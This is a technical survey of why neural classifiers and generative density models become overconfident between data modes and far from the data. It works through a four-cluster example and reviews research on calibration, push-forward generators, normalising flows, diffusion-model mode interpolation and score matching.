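# Overconfidence of neural density models and classifiers between modes and far from the data

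## What confidence means where there is no data

A neural network's training examples fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, but the network still produces an output everywhere else. Researchers call a model overconfident when it returns extreme values in regions without training examples. A density model, which estimates how probable each input is, may assign high probability to inputs in such a region. A classifier, which estimates the probability of each class given an input, may put nearly all its probability on one class there.

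Neural networks can be overconfident away from the data because training constrains them only where there is data. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, observe that neural networks generally extrapolate arbitrarily, and that a network whose output is a measure of uncertainty extrapolates that measure arbitrarily too. This matters when someone acts on the number. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, motivate their work with a medical diagnosis system that can send an unusual case to a human doctor when its stated probability is low. If that probability is wrongly high, the system doesn't refer the case to the doctor.

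### Densities, energies and scores

A probability density p(x) gives the probability per unit of volume around an input x. A mode is a separate region of high probability, and one class of inputs may have several, such as photographs of a car from the front and photographs from the side. An off-distribution point is an input in a region where the training distribution has almost no probability.

Many neural density models output an energy E(x), a single number that is low where the density p(x) is high, rather than the density itself. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard relation, p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the partition function Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over the whole space and makes the total probability equal to one. Adding a constant to every energy rescales Z to match and leaves the density unchanged, so only differences in energy affect the density.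 Because the total probability is fixed, lowering the energy in one region reduces the probability everywhere else, even far away. For a Gaussian cluster with centre m and standard deviation σ, the energy is |x − m|²/2σ² plus a constant.

Computing Z is intractable in high dimensions. A model can avoid it by learning the score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, which equals −∇E(x) and does not involve Z. The score points where density rises fastest. It is zero at the top of a mode, but also halfway between two equal and symmetric modes, where the density may be tiny, so a zero score does not necessarily indicate a mode. In principle the score determines the whole density, because adding it up along a path from a reference point gives the change in log density. But a path between modes has to cross the gap between them, where training examples are missing.

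### Class probabilities, confidence and divergence

The posterior P(k | x) is the probability of class k given the input x. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(k) p(x | k), the prior probability of the class times its density at x. Dividing by the sum over classes makes the probabilities add to one. If the density is replaced by exp(−E_k(x)), where E_k is the energy for class k, the rule becomes P(k | x) ∝ P(k) exp(−E_k(x)). *Free Energy Manifold* (Park and Matsumoto, 2026) uses this form to obtain class probabilities from a learned energy network.

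The softmax exponentiates each number in a list and divides each result by their total. Ordinary classifiers also end with a softmax. Their last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A model's confidence at x is the largest of those probabilities.

Adding the same constant to every class's energy doesn't change the class probabilities, but raising one class's energy by 1 cuts its odds against the others to about 37% of what they were. Such an offset doesn't change the score, so Park and Matsumoto add a classification loss to their score-based training to fix the classes' relative energy levels. This loss is also computed on observed examples.

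Researchers often compare a model's posterior q with a true posterior p using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over classes of p_k log(p_k/q_k). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the true probability is one third for each of three classes and a model gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.98 with natural logarithms. If a model gives zero probability to a possible class, the divergence is infinite. Software usually prevents this by replacing zeros with a tiny floor. With three equally likely classes and a floor of 10⁻¹², the largest possible value is 17.32, and a reported divergence of that size depends on the programmer's choice of floor as well as the model's error.

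### Four clusters in the plane

Park and Matsumoto test their network on three classes, two with a single mode and one with two. Their main version has five dimensions, a distance scale of 2.0 for the modes and a standard deviation of 0.4. A two-dimensional version with the same scale and spread preserves the difficulty and allows exact arithmetic. Classes A and C are Gaussian clusters centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Class B has two modes, at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), each with half of its probability. The three classes have equal priors. Park and Matsumoto do not print coordinates; this layout is original to this report, as are all the posterior values given for it, which are calculated from Bayes' rule.

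After common factors cancel, class A has weight exp(u), class C has weight exp(−u), and class B has weight cosh(v), the average of exp(v) and exp(−v), where u = 12.5(x₁ + x₂) and v = 12.5(x₁ − x₂). The posterior probability of a class is its weight divided by the sum of all three.

| Input | Where it lies | A | B | C | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | centre of A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.33 |
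| (0, 0) | midpoint of B's modes | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| (0.07, 0.07) | 0.1 from the origin towards A | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| (0.21, 0.21) | 0.3 from the origin towards A | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| (0.21, −0.21) | 0.3 from the origin towards a mode of B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| (2, 0) | halfway from A to a mode of B | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
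| (10, 10) | far outside, beyond A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |

The origin is about seven standard deviations from every cluster centre. All three weights equal 1 there, so the exact posterior is one third each. On the way to A, the probability of A passes 50% only 0.03 from the origin and reaches 83% at a distance of 0.1 and 99.5% at 0.3, while the density stays more than 400 million times lower than at its peak. The posterior is evenly split at the origin because three tiny densities happen to match there, not because data is scarce, since data is nearly as scarce at 0.3.

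The table contains three kinds of off-distribution point, and the difficulties discussed later differ between them. The origin lies between two modes of one class, B. The true energy of B rises by about 24 from either mode to this midpoint, but a trained network can leave a low-energy ridge, a path of wrongly low energy between the modes. The point (2, 0) lies between clusters of different classes, where a classifier must put a decision boundary somewhere. A is twice as probable as B at this point because each mode of B holds only half of that class. The point (10, 10) lies far outside all the data, with every cluster on the same side of it. In a space with many dimensions, a single input can be more than one of these kinds at once. The origin already is, since it is also halfway between A and C.

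### Two standards for a right answer

If the generating distribution is known, Bayes' rule determines the correct posterior at every point, including points where no sample will ever fall. Park and Matsumoto apply this exact-posterior standard at the midpoint, where symmetry makes the true posterior uniform. The standard is demanding, and it does not favour low confidence in general. A model that assigned each class a probability of one third at a distance of 0.3 from the origin would be almost as wrong as a uniform prediction can be. The exact confidence is above 0.9 on about nine tenths of the square whose corners are the four cluster centres.

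Confidence in B at the midpoint can also be correct. If we move A and C out to (4, 4) and (−4, −4) and leave B where it is, the exact probability of B at the origin becomes 1 to within 10⁻³², so the same output from the same model would be correct. It is an error in the original layout because two other classes are as close to the origin as B is.

Far from the data, the exact posterior can be even more confident. With only classes A and C, the log odds for A are 25(x₁ + x₂), and their magnitude grows without limit as x moves away from the boundary between the classes. The log odds are linear in x for any two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, meaning that their spreads match in every direction. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) uses the version for many classes, in which the exact posterior with equal priors is a softmax of logits. For such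 data, a classifier that keeps becoming more certain with distance is therefore doing what Bayes' rule requires.

The weakness of that argument is that it relies on the tails, and no finite sample reveals how a density behaves a hundred standard deviations out. If A and C were Student t distributions with equal scale, whose tails fall off as a power of distance, the posterior would return to an even split far enough away. With ten thousand degrees of freedom, such a distribution is practically impossible to tell from a Gaussian in a sample of ordinary size. The two models therefore fit the data equally well but disagree completely about distant inputs, and for photographs or medical records nobody knows the generating distribution well enough to say which is right.

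The other standard is therefore to treat a near-uniform output as an expression of ignorance. Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier. Segonne and colleagues give a Bayesian reason for a similar requirement: a prediction should fall back on the prior where the data provide no information. If K classes are equally common, the prior for each is 1/K. But if a disease affects one patient in a thousand, a classifier that reported 50% on every unfamiliar scan would overstate the risk relative to the prior rather than express ignorance. Most work on classifiers still uses 1/K as the target.

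Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, bring the two standards together. They write the input distribution as a mixture of a familiar part, with density p(x | in), and an unfamiliar part, with density p(x | out), and assume that labels in the unfamiliar part are uniform. Bayes' rule then gives

P(k | x) = [P(k | x, in) p(x | in) + λ p(x | out)/K] / [p(x | in) + λ p(x | out)],

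where λ is the prior probability of the unfamiliar part divided by that of the familiar part. Where familiar inputs dominate, the classifier's own posterior survives. Where unfamiliar ones dominate, the answer approaches 1/K, and it does so as the exact posterior of the larger model.

For the four clusters, if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the square from −10 to 10 in each coordinate and are as common as familiar ones, the probability of A at its own centre is 0.995. At 0.3 from the origin towards A, it falls from 0.995 to 0.333. The familiar and unfamiliar parts of the model have equal density about 1.25 from the centre of A, or roughly three standard deviations, and confidence drops around that distance. Making unfamiliar inputs a hundred times rarer only increases this distance to 1.74, so the uniform answer in the gap is not very sensitive to λ. It does depend on including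 an unfamiliar part in the model and assuming that its labels are uniform.

The assumption that a classifier should assign equal probability to every class far from its training data is open to dispute. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish two kinds of distribution shift (a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on). In the first, the input belongs to a new class, so none of the available labels is right. In the second, a familiar class appears in a new form, such as a cartoon of a cat given to a model trained on photographs. The cartoon has a right label, which a good model might well find, so equal probabilities would be too cautious. They seem the least bad answer when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown an aeroplane.

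Even a perfect posterior would not show which inputs are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues stress that uncertainty about the label is separate from uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the training distribution. They tried to use the uncertainty of trained classifiers to distinguish ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply from images outside the ImageNet classes. The area under the ROC curve was only around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

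Uncertainty also differs by source. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits. A shape between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous however much data one has, and the paper calls this uncertainty aleatoric. A picture of clothing should produce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. In the four-cluster example, the even split at the origin is entirely aleatoric because the distribution is known. The near-uniform answer in Meinke and Hein's model, 0.3 away, stands in for epistemic uncertainty.

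### Why calibration leaves these points free

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. For outcomes of 0 or 1, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines calibration to mean that the average outcome is v among all inputs that receive the prediction v. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the prediction and that average outcome, over the distribution of inputs.

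Calibration is an average, so a model can be calibrated and still be badly wrong for a few inputs. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history, who are a small part of the data and hardly affect the total. An off-distribution point is the limiting case of such a group. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) states that calibration depends only on the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes, so where an input lies does not matter, and an input that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing.

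A model can be well calibrated without using the input. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives an example in which 60% of cases belong to one class, and a model that assigns that class a probability of 60% in every case has a perfect ECE but poor accuracy. For the four clusters, a model that gives each class a probability of one third everywhere would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless at the centre of A.

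Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, define a pointwise calibration error that would be useful here. At an input x, it is the gap between the model's confidence and the true probability that its predicted label is correct. A low ECE does not imply a low pointwise error, since overconfidence at one input can cancel underconfidence at another. The true probability also can't be observed from a single labelled example. Horowitz and Gal show that the pointwise error at a neighbour of a training example is at most the error at that example, plus a term for how much the two predictions differ, plus the difference in their true probabilities of being correct. The last term is the obstacle away from the data. For example, the true probability of A drops from 1 at the centre of A to two thirds at (2, 0), and a sample with no points near (2, 0) does not reveal the drop.

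In the example, about one draw in 26 billion falls within 0.3 of the origin. A model could match the exact posterior everywhere outside that disc and give B a probability of 1 everywhere inside it. Its probabilities would be wrong by two thirds at the midpoint and by more than 0.99 at the edge nearest A, yet its expected calibration error would rise by less than one part in a billion, which no realistic test set would detect. If the inputs in use shifted towards the disc, the calibration error would be averaged over a different distribution, and the low error measured before the shift would place no limit on it.

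## Why smooth generative models place probability between modes

Generative models produce new samples resembling their training data, so researchers can easily observe errors in the gap between two modes by counting the samples that land there. Most of these models turn random noise into data through a continuous function. If a continuous function produces samples in two modes, it must also produce some in the space between them.

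### One network applied to Gaussian noise

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are trained differently, but both generate samples by drawing a vector from a standard Gaussian and passing it through a neural network g. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, call these push-forward models and show that how well they can fit a distribution with several modes depends on the Lipschitz constant of g. This constant, written Lip(g), is the largest rate at which the output can change with the input. If Lip(g) is 10, two input vectors 0.1 apart produce outputs at most 1 apart.

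The Gaussian spreads its probability over a single connected region. To produce two modes, g has to send part of this region to each, and noise near the border between the parts lands in the gap. A steeper g leaves less noise in this border zone, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum probability per unit of the zone's thickness. Among all regions that hold a share a of the Gaussian's probability, a half-space has the least probability along its boundary, φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) per unit of thickness, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. For a split into equal halves, this minimum is φ(0), or about 0.4.

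Salmona and colleagues extend the inequality to the output of g. Because g can stretch the border zone by at most a factor of Lip(g), every region A of the data space satisfies

Lip(g) × (boundary probability of A) ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(probability of A)).

They apply this to a target with two Gaussian modes, which have centres m₁ and m₂, a common standard deviation σ, and shares λ and 1 − λ of the probability. On the plane halfway between the centres, the boundary probability is exp(−‖m₂ − m₁‖²/(8σ²))/(σ√(2π)). Any g that reproduces the target exactly must then satisfy

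Lip(g) ≥ σ exp(‖m₂ − m₁‖²/(8σ²) − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2).

The bound grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the modes. It is largest when the two have equal shares, because the last term is then zero.

Class B of the four-cluster example has modes 5.66 apart and σ = 0.4, so the bound is about 2.9 × 10¹⁰. The bound contains the factor e²⁵, and the exponent 25 differs only by log 2 from the rise in B's energy between a mode and the midpoint. The required steepness is therefore roughly proportional to the ratio of B's density at a mode to its density at the midpoint.

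No practical network is that steep. If a generator has a Lipschitz constant of 100 and treats the two modes symmetrically, then by the same theorem at least 0.66% of its samples fall in the strip between the modes that is more than five standard deviations from both centres. Exact sampling from class B would put about one sample in 3.5 million there. Raising the constant to 1,000 reduces the minimum only tenfold.

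Trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE and a GAN on 50,000 points from two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres at −m and m. At m = 10, the VAE put many samples between the modes, while the GAN avoided the gap but lost parts of the target distribution. For both models, the probability in the gap was about the minimum possible given their Lipschitz constants. An exact fit at m = 10 would need a Lipschitz constant of 5 × 10²¹, and as the modes moved apart, the measured constants were soon far smaller than an exact fit required.

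Adding layers doesn't solve this. The VAE's Lipschitz constant grew only linearly with depth, and a deeper GAN was less stable. Spectral normalisation, a common way to stabilise GANs, caps the constant at 1, and under that cap the GAN produced only one of the two modes. When Salmona and colleagues let the constant rise to 5, 15 and 25, the GAN began to produce both modes but also became more prone to collapse. Designers therefore have to give up some training stability to get a cleaner gap between the modes.

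The more modes a generator produces, the more borders between them its noise space must contain. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian et al., 2023) studies a generator that produces m well-separated modes equally often. It shows that, for suitably large Lipschitz constants L, the share of valid samples is at most 1 − 0.22(d/L)√(log m), where d is the smallest distance between mode centres. The best arrangement divides the noise space into equal cones that meet at the centre. Trained GANs tended towards this arrangement, and a truncation method that enforces it improved their samples.

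### Invertible flows

A normalising flow is a push-forward model with an invertible network f. Because f is invertible, the flow's density can be computed exactly as the Gaussian density at the matching noise vector divided by the factor by which f stretches volume there, so too little stretching makes the energy too low. One map that reproduces class B exactly stretches the centre of the noise cloud by 2.9 × 10¹⁰ along the line joining the modes and by 0.4 across it, which gives the correct midpoint density of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. If the stretch along the line were only 1,000, the midpoint density would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and the energy about 17 too low. The flow would then have a low-energy ridge between B's modes, and applying Bayes' rule would give unwarranted confidence in B there.

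Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) derive a related limit from topology in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*. An invertible map that is continuous in both directions preserves the number of separate pieces, so it can't turn one connected cloud into two disconnected ones. It can approximate them, but as the approximation improves, the bi-Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the map and its inverse can stretch distances, must grow without bound. A corollary extends this to targets that have some probability everywhere but are close to a disconnected distribution, such as a mixture of distant Gaussians. The theorem also covers other mismatches, such as holes in the data, but it gives no explicit rate like the exponential one for two Gaussians.

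The limit applies most directly to residual flows, which cap the Lipschitz constant of part of each layer to guarantee invertibility. With a cap of κ < 1, a layer can stretch distances by at most 1/(1 − κ). Reproducing class B would take at least 35 layers with κ = 0.5 and at least 11 with κ = 0.9. In plots by Cornish and colleagues, a 10-layer residual flow places some probability outside two planar targets, and a 100-layer flow places less there. Many other flows have no cap and can in principle approximate such targets arbitrarily closely. However, a very steep map is difficult to invert in finite-precision arithmetic, which makes the computed densities unreliable.

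One remedy is to mix several flows, but the computation needed for the exact density of L layers with I flows each grows as I^L. An earlier method, RAD, avoids this growth by partitioning the data space. However, its density is discontinuous, which makes training difficult, and the reported results cover only simple two-dimensional densities.

Cornish and colleagues instead use a continuous family of maps and choose one at random, with probabilities that depend on the noise vector. Noise that would have landed in the gap can then go to a mode. On every tabular dataset they tried, a 10-layer residual flow of this kind had a higher test likelihood than an ordinary 100-layer one with about ten times as many parameters. However, the density can no longer be computed exactly, so users have to estimate it by repeated sampling. Test likelihood is also weak evidence of how much probability the model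 places in the gap, since test examples almost never fall there.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model builds its map from many small steps. Training adds increasing amounts of noise to the data and fits a network to the score at each noise level. Generation starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves the sample along the network's estimate of the score. Many versions also add a little noise at each step.

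Salmona and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the same two-Gaussian task, and it neither interpolated between the modes like the VAE nor collapsed like the GAN. The results were similar with 10,000 noisy copies each of an image of a 3 and an image of a 7, except that the diffusion model produced the two digits in the wrong proportions. The Lipschitz constant of the diffusion model's network stayed well below the GAN's. The researchers say this is probably because the model applies the network many times during generation, so the complete map can be much steeper than the network itself.

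The formula for the score supports this explanation. Halfway between two equal Gaussian modes, the score has a slope of ‖m₂ − m₁‖²/(4σ⁴) − 1/σ², which grows with the square of the distance between the modes rather than exponentially. For class B the slope is 306, compared with 2.9 × 10¹⁰ for a map that turns noise into data in a single step.

A network that could represent this slope may still fail to learn it. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal et al., 2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three one-dimensional Gaussians with means 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviation 0.05, then drew 100 million samples from it. Some samples fell between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, which the paper calls mode interpolation. These samples became rarer further from the modes. An exact sampler would produce a value more than six standard deviations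 from the mean of its Gaussian only about once in 500 million draws.

When Aithal and colleagues moved the third mean from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. More training data and more sampling steps also reduced interpolation. In a square grid of 25 two-dimensional Gaussians, interpolated samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. When the grid was rotated into a diamond, these samples still followed its sides, not the horizontal axis.

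If this pattern carries over to the four-cluster example, where the interpolated samples fall depends on whether one model learns all the classes or each class has its own. In a joint model, neighbouring clusters belong to different classes, so interpolated samples would fall along the sides of the square, near points such as (2, 0). A separate model of class B has only two modes, and its interpolated samples would fall between them, near the origin.

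Aithal and colleagues trace the samples in the gap to an overly smooth score. Between the modes at 1 and 2, the exact score of the clean data changes from about −190 at 1.49 to about 190 at 1.51. The network's score changes more gradually, so it pushes samples near the middle too weakly towards either mode before generation ends. When the researchers used the true score in the same sampling procedure, no interpolated samples appeared. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because only the score changed.

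The two sets of results are compatible. Neighbouring modes were 20 standard deviations apart in both one-dimensional tests, so relative distance doesn't explain the difference, but the number of samples probably does. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) found that about 0.005% of a standard diffusion model's samples fell outside the modes in a similar test. At that rate, such samples would be almost invisible in an ordinary histogram, but 100 million draws would include about 5,000 of them. Diffusion models aren't subject to the exponential limit on push-forward networks, but training doesn't guarantee an accurate score between modes.

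### From Gaussians to images

The same mechanism may also explain faults in generated images, but this is less certain. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on simple drawings in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appear at most once. About 5% of its images repeated a shape. In a two-dimensional projection of the network's internal representation, images with two squares lay between images with one square in different positions. They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of the hands it generated had extra or missing fingers. They treat a sixth finger as analogous to a second square, but they don't identify which modes such a hand would lie between.

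A result for images also differs from the Gaussian pattern. Bhosale and colleagues generated pictures of chessboards and counted those that broke the rules of chess. Between 62% and 70% of a standard model's boards were illegal, and raising the number of sampling steps from 50 to 250 had no clear effect.

Aithal and colleagues also found a way to detect interpolated samples. At each step, a diffusion model's output implies a prediction of the finished sample. This prediction settles near the end of generation for ordinary samples but keeps changing for interpolated ones. Discarding samples whose predictions had high variance removed 95% of the faulty one-dimensional samples and kept 98% of the valid ones. For images of hands, it removed 80% of the faulty samples and kept 81% of the valid ones, based on about 130 images that the researchers labelled manually.

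*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector did much worse on images. Discarding the 10% of images with the highest variance removed only 12% of the faulty images on one shapes dataset, 18% on another and 9% on a dataset of hands. Discarding images at random would remove about 10%. Triaridis and colleagues generated the images in only 25 or 50 steps, which may have made the variance less informative. The detector still worked well on two-dimensional Gaussians, where discarding 5% of the samples removed up to 71% of the faulty ones.

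### Does a steeper score prevent leakage?

Bhosale and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that smooth scores cause leakage. Let x be a point at distance δ from the data region. Let C be the lowest density the model assigns within that region, S the largest magnitude of its score nearby, and L the Lipschitz constant of the score. Then

p(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2).

The proof follows a straight line from the nearest point of the data region to x. At the start, the log density can fall at a rate of at most S, and this rate can change by at most L per unit of distance. Integrating the largest possible rate of fall along the line gives the exponent. The lower bound on the density decreases with distance, which agrees with Aithal and colleagues' observation that interpolation is rarer across wide gaps.

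Bhosale and colleagues conclude that a small L forces probability into the gap and that raising L can reduce the leakage. The second claim doesn't follow from the inequality, because a larger L reduces the lower bound on the density but not necessarily the density itself. For example, a model with a narrow false mode at the midpoint would have a large L and still leak badly.

The L term is also unnecessary. S already limits the score along the whole line, so the log density can fall by at most Sδ. This gives the stronger bound p(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ).

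L does matter in a different version of the argument. The score is zero at both a mode and the midpoint, so the log density can fall by at most Lh²/4 over the distance h between them. For class B, L must therefore be at least about 12 to give the correct midpoint density. The true score has a slope of 306 at the midpoint, so a much smoother score could still give the right density there. Smoothness makes leakage unavoidable only when it is extreme. Otherwise, the amount of leakage depends on the score the network has learned.

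The better evidence comes from experiments. In a one-dimensional test by Bhosale and colleagues, stronger weight regularisation and smaller training sets both made the score smoother and put more samples in the gap between modes. In generated images of hands, the error in the score accounted for 44% of the variation in the number of faulty images.

### Three remedies

Triaridis and colleagues developed dynamic guidance, which changes the sampling procedure. At each step, it pushes the unfinished sample towards the class to which a classifier trained on noisy images assigns the highest probability. Ordinary classifier guidance fixes the class before generation starts, and that class may suit the initial noise badly. On one of the two shapes datasets, dynamic guidance reduced faulty images by 74% and ordinary guidance reduced them by 11%. On the other, dynamic guidance reduced them by 73%,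 while ordinary guidance increased them by 2%.

*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) corrects the score without a classifier. The method estimates the second derivative of the score by evaluating the network at slightly shifted inputs, then subtracts a multiple of it from the score. The second derivative is large on either side of the sharp turn between modes and close to zero at the modes, so the correction mainly changes the score between them. In higher dimensions, the method uses the Laplacian, which sums second derivatives over all directions, and estimates it from a few random directions.

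Bhosale and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, variance-guided score modulation, adds a penalty that is large where the slope of the score is small, and weights the final, low-noise steps more heavily. Computing the full slope is impractical for images, so they estimate it from the reciprocal of the variance the network predicts for each step.

The table gives the percentage reduction in faulty samples relative to each paper's own baseline.

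| Remedy | 1-D Gaussians | 2-D Gaussians | Shapes | Hands | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic guidance | – | 70–76 | 73–74 | 45 | a classifier for noisy images; 8% more generation time |
| Laplacian sharpening | 89 | 78 | 65 | – | six extra network evaluations per corrected step on images |
| Variance-guided modulation | 48 | 9 | 90 | 54–78 | training or fine-tuning; none at generation |

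These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines and definitions differ. The standard model of Chandran and colleagues produced 6% faulty shape images, while that of Bhosale and colleagues produced 29.5%. Bhosale and colleagues also count missing shapes as faults, which matters for Laplacian sharpening. In the test by Chandran and colleagues, sharpening reduced repeated shapes from 6.0% to 2.1% of images but increased blank images from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the share of good images barely changed, from 92.1% to 92.0%. The correction pushed samples out of the gap without bringing them to a mode. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the method is sensitive to its settings.

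In the one-dimensional test of variance-guided modulation, the error in the score fell from 10.6 to 7.8 as the faulty samples decreased, which fits the proposed mechanism. The evidence from images is more ambiguous. Out of 190,000 generated chessboards, a standard model produced 60,842 that were both legal and absent from the training data. Learning the variance as well raised this number to 69,950, and adding the penalty raised it to 77,421, so more than half the gain came from learning the variance. Part of the rest may come from adding less noise during generation rather than from a steeper score, because the penalty also favours small predicted variances. Too strong a penalty increased the number of faulty samples again.

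### Does guidance cause mode collapse?

Bhosale and colleagues state that dynamic guidance causes mode collapse, the loss of whole modes from a model's output. Their evidence is a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.23 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. Both scores depend on the network that supplies the image features, here CLIP. With their own method, their latent diffusion model reached a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.51.

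They took the guidance figures from the paper by Triaridis and colleagues, which reports them for the strongest guidance tested. Without guidance, the same model has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of only 0.26. Guidance at half the strength raises precision to 0.77 and leaves recall unchanged. The model that Bhosale and colleagues used already had a recall of 0.41 before they applied their method, so most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.51 comes from the underlying models.

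Dynamic guidance does reduce diversity by other measures. Recall, computed with features from the Inception network, fell from 0.61 to 0.52 at the recommended setting, and to 0.33 when guidance acted at every step instead of only in the middle of generation. Triaridis and colleagues also report that some classes appear too often. Balancing the classes after generation lowered the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, from 25.6 to 15.5. These results suggest distorted class proportions and some loss of variety at the recommended setting, but not the collapse that Bhosale and colleagues describe.

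A separate limitation is that any remedy that relies on the model's own density can correct only errors to which the model assigns low probability. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from errors to which a video model assigns high probability. A ball that suddenly jumps across the scene may be a low-probability error, while a ball that bounces higher each time may be a high-probability one. For one video model, steering samples towards higher model density raised the score on a test of physical realism from 26.3 to 27.9, and adding an external measure of plausibility raised it to 28.4.

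Zheng and colleagues associate mode interpolation with improbable errors, which is reasonable if the model's density is low in the gap and the sampler just stops there. If the gap contains a low-energy ridge, however, the model's density there is itself too high, and steering by that density may leave samples on the ridge.

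## How a low-energy ridge turns into an overconfident posterior

Samples from a generative model may not reveal a low-energy ridge. If the energy at the top of the ridge is 13 units above the energy at the modes, the density there is about two millionths (e⁻¹³) of the density at a mode, and most users would never see a sample from it. The posterior from Bayes' rule is much more sensitive to the same error because it depends on the relative densities of the classes at a single input, however small those densities are.

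### From an energy error to an error in the odds

Let E_k(x) be the true energy of class k, and suppose a network returns E_k(x) + e_k(x) instead. Under Bayes' rule, P(k | x) ∝ P(k) exp(−E_k(x)), these errors multiply the true odds of class j against class k by exp(e_k(x) − e_j(x)). Whatever the size of the true energies, the odds are wrong by a factor of about 10 if the two errors differ by 2.3, and by a factor of about 100 if they differ by 4.6.

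At the origin of the four-cluster example, the exact energy of class B is about 24 units above its modes, and each class has a probability of one third. If a network makes B's energy there 1 unit too low and gets the other classes right, the probability of B rises to 58%. An error of 2 units raises it to 79%. An error of 5 units raises it to 98.7%, even though the network still reproduces about four fifths of the true rise in energy.

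The error also affects points away from the midpoint. Suppose B's energy is 11 units too low everywhere near the origin, so that it rises by 13 instead of 24. At a distance of 0.3 from the origin towards A, the exact probability of A is 99.5%, but the network gives B 99.7%. The network favours B up to a distance of about 0.62. In this area it is confident in the wrong class, which is worse than being too confident at a point where the classes tie.

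### What score matching leaves open

Score matching trains the slope of the energy, but calculating a posterior with Bayes' rule requires the energy's value. The loss is the Fisher divergence, which is half the squared difference between the model's score and the data's score, averaged over the data, so regions without data contribute nothing.

Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, show how little the loss depends on the relative weights of separate modes. They consider two Gaussians with centres −µ and µ, standard deviation σ and weights π and 1 − π. Their formula for the score can be written as

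s(x) = −x/σ² + (µ/σ²) tanh(µx/σ² − ½ log(π/(1 − π))).

The weight π appears only inside the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Changing π just moves the point where the function switches between these values.

*Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) uses µ = 5 and σ = 1 as an example. Changing the weight of the left mode from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the switch from −0.14 to 0.14, where the density is only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The two distributions differ greatly, but their scores are nearly the same wherever a sample is likely to fall.

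Wenliang and Kanagawa calculated the divergence for several cases. When the data's modes had equal weights, the divergence was 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ for a model that gave one mode a weight of 0.1, and 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ for a model that gave it 0.001. When the data had only one mode, a model that put 99.9% of its probability in a second, distant mode that contained no data had a divergence of just 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Errors in training a neural network would hide differences this small.

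In principle, any positive density between the modes is enough to determine their weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Fisher divergence of zero implies equal distributions when the region of positive density is connected, but not when it consists of separate pieces. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) points out that a nearly empty gap causes much the same problem in practice, because it contains too few samples to determine the weights. The paper suggests finding the clusters first, fitting a model to each, and weighting each model by the number of samples in its cluster.

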